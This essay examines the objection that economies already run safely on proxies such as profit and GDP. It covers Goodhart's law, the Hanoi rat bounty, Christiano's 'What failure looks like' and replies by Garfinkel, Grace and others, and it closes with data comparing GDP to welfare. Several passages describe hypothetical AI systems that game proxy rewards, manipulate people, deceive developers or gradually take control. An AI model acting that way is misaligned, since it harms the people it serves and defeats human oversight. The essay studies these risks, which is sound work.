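# The objection that modern economies already run safely on proxy metrics

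## What is a proxy metric, and why might AI trained on one be dangerous?

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The intended goal is what the people who chose the proxy wanted to achieve. Modern economies rely heavily on proxies. Firms pursue profit and governments pursue growth in gross domestic product (GDP), though either can be high while many people are miserable. Developers can now train AI systems to increase similar metrics, and some researchers fear that these systems will gradually push the world away from what people want. Sceptics doubt this because firms and governments have pursued imperfect metrics for generations and, they believe, the worst results were corrected along the way.

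The dispute starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had broken down, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern (1997). It is catchy but imprecise, because a measure can lose only some of its value as a guide. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, prefer the term "proxy failure" for a divergence between proxy and goal, which may be partial or complete. They model the term on "market failure", which does not imply that a market has stopped working altogether.

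### The Hanoi rat bounty

In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague. Medical researchers had recently identified rat fleas as the carrier, and rats were breeding in the city's new French-built sewers. The historian Michael Vann, who found the daily kill counts in a French archive, told the radio programme Freakonomics that the city first hired exterminators to go into the sewers. They killed 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, but the rats still seemed endless, so the officials offered the public a bounty on rats.

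Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that the authorities paid roughly a penny for each rat tail because nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall. Tails arrived by the thousand. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails just outside Hanoi, and then found farms in the suburban villages where people were breeding rats for the bounty. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the breeders cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could produce more.

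Retellings often give the story a neater ending. John and colleagues write that the rat population surged when the city ended the scheme, because breeders released their now worthless rats. Vann mentions no surge to Gilbert or Franceschini, but the example works without one. The city wanted fewer rats and used the number of tails as a proxy, but that number stopped indicating whether there were fewer rats.

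Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Here the city was the principal and the residents were its agents. John and colleagues point out that proxy failure requires agents to have more than one way of producing the proxy, and the people of Hanoi had at least four ways of producing a tail. They could kill a rat, cut off its tail and release it, breed one, or import one from the countryside. Only the first helped public health, and it meant catching a wild animal that might be carrying plague, which the city's own sewer workers had gone on strike to avoid.

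The number of people looking for alternatives also mattered. Optimization pressure is how widely and persistently an agent searches for ways to raise a proxy. Hired exterminators sent into the sewers with instructions do not search very widely. Once the city extended the offer to everyone, any resident with a cage could try a new method, and neighbours could easily copy any method that paid.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the same thing mathematically, writing *G* for the intended goal, *M* for the proxy and *ξ* (xi) for the discrepancy between them. It represents optimization by considering only the cases in which *M* exceeds some threshold, then raising the threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models strong optimization pressure similarly, by narrowing attention to the options with the highest proxy scores. In Hanoi, a household that delivered five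 tails had probably caught some rats, but one that delivered five hundred a week was probably farming them. If an official had looked only at households above some number of tails and then raised that number, discrepancy would have accounted for a larger share of the remaining households' tails, and pest control for a smaller share.

Not every proxy behaves like this. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also defines a case in which the proxy stays informative however hard anyone optimizes it, and the goal reaches its maximum too. Goodhart's law is a tendency, and one has to find out how far it applies to a given measure.

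The tail count looked excellent throughout the episode. In the version Vann gave Freakonomics, the authorities learned of the problem because a health official happened to visit a village on the edge of the city and saw a rat farm.

### Profit and GDP

Profit is a firm's revenue minus its costs. It is a fairly good proxy for usefulness, because a firm that sells a product for more than the materials and labour cost has usually made something that buyers value more than what went into it. But profit counts only the costs that the firm itself pays. If a factory's smoke damages the lungs of people living downwind, and nobody makes the factory pay, the damage does not appear in its accounts. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price.

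GDP is the market value of all the finished goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. It measures economic activity, but governments commonly treat its growth as a sign that their citizens are becoming better off. It omits unpaid work in the home, so it includes a nanny's wages for looking after a child but nothing for a parent who does the same work.

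Whether a number counts as a proxy depends on whose goal we consider. John and colleagues list profit as both a goal and a proxy. Inside a company, profit is the goal, and managers use performance indicators and quarterly returns as proxies for it. For society as a whole, profit and GDP are proxies for prosperity and wellbeing. A shareholder may be content with a rise in profit that leaves everyone else worse off. Likewise, an AI system that faithfully serves its owner's goal may be pursuing a poor proxy for anyone else's.

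### Training AI on outcomes

In outcome-based training, an AI system learns from a proxy of this kind. A developer has the system attempt a task many times, uses a program to score the result of each attempt, and adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. In another common method, people read and rate the system's answers, but here nobody needs to judge them because the reward depends on what happened afterwards. A developer might reward a sales system for revenue, a customer-service system for customer retention (the share of customers who stay), and an office assistant for task completion (whether a job ends up marked as done).

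Each of these rewards stands in for something vaguer. Retention rises when customers like the service, but also when they cannot work out how to cancel. If the score depends only on retention, training strengthens whichever behaviour raises it more.

A proxy metric can fail without anyone intending to game it. The breeders of Hanoi knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues cite machine learning research in which proxy failure follows from optimization alone. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* goes further, arguing that deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on which most current AI rests, is by definition a process in which a measure is the target. A city government that grows suspicious of its target can send someone to look, but a training process is guided only by the score unless the people running it step in. The paper infers that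 AI is likely to heighten whatever risks metrics already carry. That seems reasonable, though it leaves open how large those risks were to begin with and how often the people in charge will notice a problem and intervene.

### "What failure looks like"

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies this idea to a whole society. He thinks a real AI catastrophe will probably differ from the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. He describes the failure in two parts, both of which assume that researchers have not solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Part II concerns AI systems that come to seek influence, but the failure in Part I, "You get what you measure", does not depend on such systems.

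Its first example is a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and use it to find what would persuade him. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants to live in. His vote is known soon after the attempt to persuade him, but its effect on society may take decades to emerge and may never be measurable. The helper has to understand the situation and have reasons to expect the advice to turn out well.

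Christiano lists more such pairs. Reported crimes are easier to count than prevented ones. A survey can record how satisfied people say they are with their lives without showing whether those lives are good. It is easier to make people feel less uncertain than to inform them better, and easier to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources.

Existing institutions already favour easily measured goals, and Christiano argues that machine learning widens this advantage. It can test far more strategies and search through far more possible actions than any sales department could, but only where there is something to score. At present, he writes, people who think and talk about the future they want are a powerful force in shaping it. He expects that force to weaken over time relative to kinds of reasoning sharpened by trial and error, though he does not say that humans will reason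 any worse than they do now.

People will naturally try to use AI's new power by writing proxies for what they care about. Christiano gives four examples of how these proxies then stop matching people's goals.

Corporations set out to deliver value to consumers and measure that value by profit. For a while, making better products may be the best way to raise profit. As corporations search more widely, they find other ways, and eventually profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators (getting the officials who oversee an industry to serve it), extortion and theft.

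Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable corporations, and some try to use the money to change the world. They end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have had an effect.

Police forces work to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. Eventually they do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens into a false sense of security.

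Legislators look for laws that appear to solve real problems and help constituents. In the long run, the surest way to keep up that appearance is to damage the public's ability to notice problems and to tell increasingly convincing stories about where the world is heading.

In each of Christiano's examples, unlike in Hanoi, the pressure to improve the proxy ends up corrupting the means by which someone might have discovered the failure. The rat breeders had no influence over the inspector who walked into their village. But complaints lower a police force's score, and they are also how a city finds out that its police are abusive. Similarly, an investor learns about results from the people who profit from reporting good ones. Where this happens, a proxy can fail badly while every available measurement still looks fine.

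Christiano expects people to recognize the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions for a while, but he expects these repairs to stop working eventually. He does not expect everyone to agree at any point that things have gone wrong. Much of the public would vaguely sense it, and populist movements might push for poorly targeted reforms. Some states might slow down, but they would fall behind the others economically and militarily. Educated opinion would be understandably divided, because people really would be getting richer for a while. In what he calls "going out with a whimper", humans would gradually lose the ability to influence the course of their society, without a battle or an obvious culprit.

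All of this is a story with no data, dates or model, and it relies heavily on the word "eventually". Christiano himself says that none of the concerns is new. The story is useful because it sets out a sequence of claims that readers can examine separately: some goals are much easier to measure than others, machine learning favours those goals, pursuing them hard ends in manipulation, and human correction fails to keep up.

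A sceptic is likely to object to the third of these claims. Christiano grants that the early stages would not look very different from corporate lobbying against the public interest, or from ordinary principal-agent problems. He even expects legitimate debate over whether the AI systems' goals would be much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. But firms were committing the abuses he lists, such as manipulating customers and courting regulators, long before anyone trained a neural network. Their managers have tried one method after another of raising profit, and their rivals have copied whatever worked, so many clever people have long used trial and error to pursue an easily measured goal. If this leads where Christiano says, why has it not already done so?

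## What does the objection claim, and who has made it?

Sceptics tend to make this objection briefly and to leave parts of it unstated. In full, it goes something like this:

1. Modern economies have pursued proxies such as profit and GDP for generations.
2. They have pursued those proxies harder and harder.
3. Over the same period, life has become much better for most people.
4. Life improved despite the proxies' faults because corrective mechanisms, such as competition, regulation and loss of reputation, caught the worst failures.
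5. AI systems trained on proxies will add more optimization pressure of the same kind, and the same mechanisms will catch their failures too.
6. Therefore, AI systems trained on proxies will probably not bring about the slow disaster described in *What failure looks like*.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, though profit is a far older target than GDP, which governments began to estimate regularly only in the twentieth century. Premise 2 is harder to check than it looks. Profits and output have grown enormously, but they could have grown without anyone searching harder for ways to raise them. Checking the premise requires evidence about the search itself, such as how many strategies firms try and how quickly they copy the ones that work.

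Testing premise 3 requires long-run data on health, income and how people feel about their lives, compared with profit and GDP over the same years. Most measures of wellbeing have risen a great deal since the industrial revolution, so the main doubt is how much of that rise is due to relying on the proxies.

Premise 4 is a causal claim. Case histories can help test it by showing how long courts, regulators or rival firms took to act on a harm, and how much damage it had done by then. A competing explanation is that vaccines, fertilizer and electricity improved life faster than bad metrics damaged it. If so, the corrective mechanisms may have been weak all along, and the record is poor evidence of whether they could handle more damage.

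Premise 5 is a prediction. Experiments in which AI systems pursue business metrics can test part of it. The history of past corrections can also test part of it, if it shows how many depended on a person who hesitated or objected.

The sceptics argue from different premises. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, appeals to the historical record, and a pseudonymous critic of Christiano appeals to the way people try out new tools. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, compares AI systems with corporations. The economist Robin Hanson bases his version on principal-agent theory.

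### The track record

Garfinkel observed that since the industrial revolution people seem to have used more and more proxies, and to have optimized them more heavily, while things kept getting better. Two researchers who had asked for his comments on the economics of Christiano's scenario paraphrased the remark in a footnote. They report that he thought it made Part I of the scenario less plausible, and they describe it as an outside-view measure. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, without working through its details.

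This is the simplest form of the objection, and it has some force. Christiano's story relies on things going wrong "eventually", but two centuries is a long time for that not to have happened. Anyone who expects heavier optimization to make life worse has to explain why life has improved while so much of it was going on. If Garfinkel is right about the history, they also have to say what will change and roughly when.

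The economic record of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries counts against Christiano's story only to the extent that the story made that record unlikely. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, with trouble coming only as machine learning grows more powerful, so someone who holds that view would have expected those two centuries to go much as they did. The record does count against the cruder view that pursuing any proxy hard soon ruins whatever the proxy stood for.

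When the two researchers asked Christiano what "worse" meant, he replied that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth. He was concerned about their relative influence, because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". People could grow richer every year while steadily losing their say over where their society goes, and a chart of rising incomes would not show that loss.

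Readers of the original essay have disagreed about whether people live well in the world Part I describes. One commenter pictured a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. The commenter mentioned this picture to about six people, all at least interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found Part I convincing as a description of a world that is worse to live in from moment to moment. Garfinkel seems to have read it the same way, and his remark answers that reading better than it answers Christiano's own.

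The result also depends on the starting date. One possible start is the spread of farming, which emerged in the Near East between roughly 10,000 and 5000 BC. Farmed land fed far more people, and states followed. In *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Garfinkel said that people probably became sicker and slavery probably became more common, although violence between individuals probably fell. Farming still spread, because settled farming states could take land from hunter-gatherers. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), an online question-and-answer session, Garfinkel mentioned some evidence that people often preferred the older way of life.

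The parallel with profit is loose because early farmers were not trying to maximize a published number. But competition still rewarded something other than what people wanted, and Garfinkel doubts that anyone at the time could have done much about it. Including the transition to farming makes the track record less reassuring than if it started with the steam engine.

Garfinkel limits his comparison with earlier revolutions. He told Hear This Idea that none of them carried the risk, which AI does, of the technology itself getting out of control. He also noted that modern democracy has been common for only about a century. He finds it easy to imagine ordinary people losing political power if AI can do everyone's job and also enforce the law. That worry applies to premise 5, because regulation is one of the corrective mechanisms and voters have some influence over it.

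Garfinkel also does not conclude that AI is safe. In 2020 he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He thought this was towards the low end of estimates among people who work on the problem, but more than high enough to justify a lot of work. He also said he still felt drawn to an intuition common to *What failure looks like* and older arguments about AI risk. The intuition is that if people build systems more powerful than themselves, small differences between the systems' goals and their own could matter enormously, and it may be hard to be sure that none remain.

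### Learning by trial

The pseudonymous critic wrote in 2019, the year Christiano's essay appeared, and asked why anyone should find Part I likely enough to worry about. The main example was a diet. In the late 1940s George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US military, invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for linear optimization. This means finding the quantities **x** that make a total **c·x** as large as possible, subject to limits, **Ax ≤ b**, with no quantity below zero. For a diet, **x** lists the amount of each food, **c** gives each food's score per unit, and **A** and **b** set limits on things such as nutrients.

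Dantzig and his contemporaries used the method successfully, and it helped create the field of operations research. Dantzig also used it to plan his own diet. He studied earlier work on diets, took care to get accurate data, and ran the calculation. The result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again, and the new result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failures, he settled for a "common-sense" diet.

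Linear problems are prone to answers like these. If a food scores well per unit, the five-hundredth gallon adds as much to the score as the first, so the program keeps adding more until it reaches a limit. The formula didn't account for how quickly a person would tire of vinegar. Dantzig's score was a proxy for a good diet, and it failed as soon as he optimized it.

It also did no harm, because he read the answer and laughed it off, or at least did not drink it. The critic thinks this is the usual pattern. People invent a way of solving problems, apply it as widely as they can, quickly notice where it doesn't solve the problems they actually have, and stop using it there. This exploration rarely causes harm on a large scale.

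The critic then imagines someone in 1950 asking whether love, honour and justice would be forgotten in an age of algorithms, since none of them reduces to arithmetic. In fact, people mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, and went on valuing love, honour and justice. The critic therefore asks what makes modern machine learning different from linear optimization, or from the spread of computing in general. They accept that a sudden arrival of general intelligence would be different enough, and are unsure about Part II of Christiano's essay, but think that Part I still needs an answer to this question. They do not claim that the objection is decisive.

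According to this argument, people test new tools cheaply, look at the results, and give up on the bad ones. If it is sound, it explains how bad proxies get caught, which the track record can't do. It therefore makes premise 4 more specific and gives a reason to believe premise 5.

Garfinkel makes a similar argument about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a podcast interview released in 2020, he imagines a developer who trains a simulated cleaning robot with a simple reward that increases as the amount of dust in the house decreases. The robot throws out valuable objects because they are dusty, and rips open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. The developer adds a rule about which objects to throw away, but finds that no simple line of code captures the difference between rubbish and a treasured possession.

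Garfinkel draws an optimistic lesson from this. Developers shape a system's abilities and goals together during training, so a bad goal becomes apparent while the system is still weak. Garfinkel expects the mistake to be obvious well before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could turn a door knob. Developers can't sell a house-cleaning robot that tears up the furniture, so they have to find better ways of conveying what people want before they have a product.

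He argues that this route leads to catastrophe only if promising-looking training methods still produce murderous systems and people notice nothing seriously wrong until such a system exists. He doubts both conditions. He pictures countless training runs over several years, producing many different systems of middling ability and giving people plenty of chances to spot a problem. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, for example, he would expect people to notice failed or minor deceptions first.

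Garfinkel acknowledges that this reasoning depends on fairly gradual progress. He told 80,000 Hours that he put the probability of a really large jump in ability below 10%, a figure he called "somewhat made up". His confidence rests on people learning from mistakes, with little weight on rival AI systems keeping one another in check. He would no more count on that than endangered gorillas should count on human wars to protect them.

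Commenters on the 2019 critique objected to the comparison with Dantzig's diet. Dantzig was free to ignore his program's recommendations, so experimenting was nearly riskless. Christiano's systems act with some independence, and may do something unexpected that people don't notice right away. Reinforcement learning, the technique behind outcome-based training, also requires running the system in some environment before anyone finds out what it does. That environment can be a simulation, as with Garfinkel's robot, but an electorate is harder to simulate than a house.

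Dantzig was also well placed to catch the error because he would have had to drink the vinegar himself. Likewise, the owner of the cleaning robot owns the cushions it ruins. When a proxy hurts the person who chose it, that person has good reason to drop it. A firm whose sales system misleads customers lacks that reason, at least until the customers find out, and a firm whose factory smoke drifts downwind may never have a selfish reason to stop. Learning by trial explains why people abandon metrics that harm themselves, but premise 4 also depends on regulators, courts or angry customers to make them abandon metrics that harm somebody else.

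Another commenter questioned whether there was any precedent. They read Part I as describing a world in which AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and no earlier tool came near that. Businesses that used linear optimization still had people deciding what to make, whom to sell it to and whether the answers were silly.

The critic also argued that the effects described in Part I should start to show well before AI reaches human level, yet there was little sign of them by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use. One commenter answered that AI still had very little economic impact, and that people were already struggling to make algorithms fair, a quality nobody can measure properly. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that social media algorithms trained to maximize clicks make users more predictable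 by pushing them towards extreme views. Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, disputed that the company's system still worked this way. So people disagreed about whether the effects had appeared, and their absence in the 2010s would not settle what more capable systems do.

The other complaint was that Christiano had singled out machine learning's reliance on what can be measured, when it has many other weaknesses. For instance, it also favours problems with huge datasets. Economists have at most a few hundred yearly figures for a country's GDP, so AI might advance the study of individual markets much faster than the study of whole economies. One commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time, and that the difficulty of getting systems to do what people mean instead of what they measure seemed the most likely to remain. This is only a forecast,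 but it explains the emphasis on measurability. Unlike a shortage of data, which limits what a system can do, a bad proxy can lead a very capable system in the wrong direction.

### Grace's argument about corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, criticizes a different argument, which holds that superhuman AI systems will have goals of their own, that those goals will be terrible for humans, and that the systems will be able to act on them. One way she looks for gaps in this argument is to replace "AI systems" with "corporations" and see whether it still seems to work. This test is a *reductio*, meaning that if the same reasoning leads to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts, the reasoning must be missing something.

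She admits that a couple of parts do not carry over, but does not think they are essential. It is worth checking line by line.

| The argument about AI | How well the line fits corporations |
|---|---|
| **I. Any given superhuman AI system will probably pursue goals** | Well. Most corporations plainly do |
| Pursuing goals is economically valuable | Well. It is why investors fund them |
| Machine learning may produce systems with goals by accident | Badly. Grace leaves the wording about machine learning unchanged |
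| Systems with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently | Partly. Firms streamline themselves, but departments still quarrel |
| **II. Those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe** | Doubtfully. Most people would reject this conclusion |
| Useful goals that are not deadly are hard to find, because nobody can specify what humans want and near misses conflict with it | Well. Profit is a near miss of this kind |
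| Goals that are useful at first and deadly later are easy to find, such as maximizing a company's revenue | Almost word for word |
| Even an acceptable goal is hard to instil | Partly. The reasons given concern machine learning, though managers also stray from what owners want |
| **III. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will probably be very bad** | This follows only if one of the next two lines holds |
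| They could destroy humanity quickly, through superior technology and strategy or by rapidly improving themselves | Badly. No company has shown any sign of it |
| They could gain control gradually, because they are far more intelligent than people and so gather more power and resources | Fairly well. Large companies can do things that no individual can |

The line about revenue is the most telling. The original argument for AI risk gives the example of an AI system told to maximize company revenue, a goal that serves the company for a time and then harms society. Companies have long told their human employees to do much the same thing, so if the goal were deadly in itself, it should already have proved deadly.

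Grace concludes that the argument points to real problems with corporations, though people do not generally regard those problems as a threat to human existence. She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. If so, she writes, "the original argument needs to make reference to these things" so that it applies to AI but not to corporations.

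That demand is fair, but it means the reductio can show at most that the case for catastrophe is incomplete as stated. Someone might still complete it, perhaps with one of the differences Grace lists. She says herself that risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that she cannot see how anyone comes to think it overwhelmingly likely.

If she is right, the future might look "something like the current world". Large, powerful systems would pursue goals that differ from human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are glad the systems exist. The systems would seek power and cause trouble, which people and organized groups would keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". Elsewhere in the essay she imagines AI systems trying to maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In that scenario everyone buys huge amounts and often wonders whether it is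 too much, but killing customers never looks like the best way to increase sales.

This is close to how someone who did not find Part I of Christiano's account very frightening would describe it. Proxies drift away from what people want, and people complain but carry on. The disagreement with Christiano is then about whether things would stay that way. Grace's substitution does little to settle that, since it tests whether an argument is valid and does not measure how fast anything is getting worse.

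Grace does give a reason to expect some restraint. If systems that pursue a goal single-mindedly tend to cause disasters, they will also cause smaller problems for their users, so buyers will prefer systems that do much of what they want without ruinous side effects. This resembles Garfinkel's argument about the cleaning robot, but unlike him, Grace explains its weakness. Some of the side effects fall on other people, so the market will probably settle on systems that are more single-minded than is best for society.

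### The replies to Grace

Two researchers who published a reply to Grace accept her challenge and answer that corporations, unlike AI systems, have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each corporation has relatively few people, who only partly want the same things and lose a lot of effort trying to coordinate, so doubling its staff does not double what it can achieve. AI systems, they argue, can scale much further, and people will keep building more capable ones because some goals, such as preventing all disease, are very hard to achieve. At some point the systems would be able to overpower everyone else.

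This repairs the argument but makes it depend on a forecast about capability. The two researchers also say in passing that economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run even without AI, through competitive races to the bottom, but that this seems to happen far more slowly than AI improves, if it happens at all. So they partly accept the conclusion that Grace presents as absurd.

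On her point that buyers prefer safe products, they agree that people will mostly not build systems they *know* will turn out badly. They see the danger in cases where trial and error breaks down. People might not notice that outcomes are getting worse, as in Part I, or a method of control might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. They rightly regard whether trial and error will break down as one of the central questions in the debate, because Garfinkel's optimism depends on it continuing to work.

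One commenter on their reply pointed out that growing capability does not by itself decide who ends up in charge. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers carrying swords, crossbows and lances, and a far smaller modern force could presumably do the same. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because everyone else has modern weapons too and conspirators struggle to trust one another. Similarly, people may get better at controlling AI as it improves, partly by using some systems to watch others. One of the two researchers agreed that this mattered, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it. The researcher then fell back on a scenario like Part I, in which humans own the entire economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they want from it.

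The commenter was not convinced that this would be worse than the present, since people already deal with companies and states that are cleverer than they are, and sometimes get cheated. The commenter had occasionally bought a bad product because of shrewd marketing, but still much preferred a modern capitalist economy to the Stone Age, when humans were more directly in control. This repeats Garfinkel's argument from the track record. One reply was that optimizing proxies harder may help up to a point and do damage beyond it, and the record so far doesn't show where that point is.

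A separate response to Grace argues that she chose the wrong organizations. The largest risks should come from the most powerful systems, and the most powerful human organizations are governments. The United States and China are each much larger and stronger than any company. Governments have built stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power over their own people and caused disasters. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever, though new technology could change either.

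The author imagines a sister Earth where people have never formed a group larger than a family, and they ask us whether larger organizations would be dangerous. It would be odd to tell them about Walmart and leave out the Soviet Union. The author claims only that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports the case for AI risk or the objection to it, not that it proves the case.

That is enough to weaken the reductio, which works only if its conclusion is obviously false. Most people find it absurd that corporations threaten humanity's survival, but not that nuclear-armed governments do. The response also suggests why corporations seem so much less dangerous than governments. Some company would plausibly keep a nuclear arsenal if it could, but governments would not allow it, and they may also restrain any company that threatens to become a rival. If this is why corporations have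 done so little damage, their record is reassuring only about AI systems that are controlled by something more powerful than themselves.

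## How closely have profit and GDP tracked human welfare?

Every version of the objection assumes that the pursuit of profit and GDP went well. Testing that assumption requires a measure of welfare to compare them with. Economists have built several measures to compare with GDP, but for profit they have only partial estimates of what customers gain from firms and what bystanders lose.

### GDP against a broader measure

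In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) base their measure of welfare on a thought experiment. Someone is about to live a whole life in a country without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or whether he will die young. They call him Rawls, after the philosopher John Rawls, who used a similar "veil of ignorance" to think about justice. They ask what share of American consumption would leave him indifferent between a random life in the United States and one in, say, France. If the answer is 92%, France scores 92.

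The score takes in consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality. In its simplest form it is

log *λ* = *u*(*e* − *e*₀)/*e*₀ + log(*c*/*c*₀) + [*v*(*ℓ*) − *v*(*ℓ*₀)] − ½(*σ*² − *σ*₀²)

where *λ* (lambda) is a country's welfare as a fraction of the American level, *e* is life expectancy, *c* is average consumption, *v*(*ℓ*) is the value of people's leisure, and *σ*² measures how unequally they consume. A subscript 0 marks the American figure. The letter *u* stands for the value of a year of life in the country, so the first term is the gain or loss from living longer or shorter than Americans do. Inequality lowers the score because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and Rawls might be either. To put a price on longer life, Jones and Klenow assumed that a 40-year-old American's remaining years are worth $6 million, which is within the range that earlier studies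 recommended.

French GDP per person in 2005 was 67% of the American figure, and consumption per person was only 60%. But the French lived about three years longer, worked far fewer hours and had less inequality. In Jones and Klenow's estimate, each of these differences adds roughly ten percentage points, which raises French welfare to 92% of the American level. The table compares eight of the 13 countries for which they had detailed household surveys.

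| Country | GDP per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) | Life expectancy (years) | Hours worked per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.4 | 877 |
| United Kingdom | 75.2 | 96.6 | 78.7 | 579 |
| France | 67.2 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 535 |
| Russia | 37.0 | 20.7 | 67.1 | 753 |
| Mexico | 28.6 | 21.9 | 74.2 | 906 |
| South Africa | 16.0 | 7.4 | 60.9 | 650 |
| China | 10.1 | 6.3 | 71.7 | 888 |
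| India | 5.6 | 3.2 | 62.8 | 918 |

Across the 13 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and welfare is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Only Russia and Mexico swap places when the countries are ranked by welfare instead of GDP. Russia was richer, but Russians died about seven years younger than Mexicans. Even so, the median gap between the two measures is about 35%. With cruder data for 152 countries, Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.96 and an average gap of about 27%.

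The correlation can be this high despite such large gaps because incomes vary so much between countries. In the smaller sample they vary by a factor of more than 64, so estimates of each country's welfare based on GDP can be off by a third and still put the countries in nearly the right order. GDP is therefore a good guide to whether Italy is better off than Malawi, but a poor one for comparing France with the United States. Most government decisions that take GDP into account also involve small differences, since a tax reform might change output by a percent or two.

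Some of the agreement also arises because consumption, the largest component of Jones and Klenow's welfare measure, makes up most of GDP in most countries. The correlation shows that differences in lifespan, leisure and equality are too small to cancel out differences in income, but it doesn't show that GDP tracks an independent measure of welfare. Jones and Klenow also leave out nonfatal illness and give no direct value to the natural environment, public safety or political freedom.

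How closely GDP tracks welfare can depend heavily on a value judgment. In one study's main estimate, welfare in the United States was 106 times that in Malawi. This estimate values the years of life that Malawians lose as Malawians would, which is low because they are so poor. If the same years are valued as Americans would value them, the ratio rises to 796.

Changes over time matter more to the objection, because it is an argument about history. Jones and Klenow compared surveys of seven countries from the 1980s or early 1990s with surveys from the mid-2000s. On average, income per person grew by 2.1% a year and welfare by 3.1%, with longer lives accounting for the difference. This supports the objection, since welfare grew faster than the proxy.

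But it also means that about a third of the improvement came from something GDP doesn't count. Richer countries can afford better medicine, so GDP growth may have caused part of it. In Indonesia, though, income per person grew by only 0.39% a year between 1993 and 2006, a period that included a severe financial crisis, while life expectancy rose from about 62 to 67. That fits the rival explanation that vaccines and other technology caused much of the improvement that sceptics credit to growth. In the United States, longer working hours and rising inequality reduced welfare growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, a loss that GDP doesn't measure.

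### Official doubts about GDP

Economists who helped create national accounts warned early on against using them to measure welfare. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, quotes one of them, Simon Kuznets, as writing that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred" from its national income. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from production to people's wellbeing, and to consider whether that wellbeing could last. The expert group's *Interim Progress Report* (2025) notes that the UN's member states agreed by consensus in 2024 that it was time to address over-reliance on GDP.

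The group wants to keep GDP. It credits growth with paying for schools and health systems and with contributing indirectly to longer lives and lower infant mortality. But it objects that GDP has become a proxy for how well a society is doing, and says the two no longer move together. World output shrank in only two years between 1980 and 2025, yet growth repeatedly coincided with rising anxiety about jobs, the environment and public institutions. In Northern America, GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy began to stagnate in the early 2010s and was falling before the COVID-19 pandemic. Eastern Africa kept losing biodiversity while GDP per person rose.

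These examples show that GDP can rise for years while something people care about gets worse. But they are hand-picked, and they don't show that anyone's pursuit of GDP caused the harm. American life expectancy might have stalled even if the government had never tracked GDP.

The group also adds a detail to Ben Garfinkel's argument that life kept improving as people used more proxies. The Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes, but for decades many people's living standards stagnated and working conditions deteriorated. Someone judging the record during those decades would have reached a gloomier conclusion, and could not have known that conditions would later improve.

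Instead of a single number, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposes 31 indicators, including loneliness, unpaid care work, greenhouse gas emissions and the wealth share of the richest 1%. This list cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others worsen. The group considered adjusting household income for inequality, with or without deductions for poor health or a dirty environment, but could not agree on a headline figure. Any such figure requires someone to decide how much health is worth in income, or how much inequality a society should tolerate.

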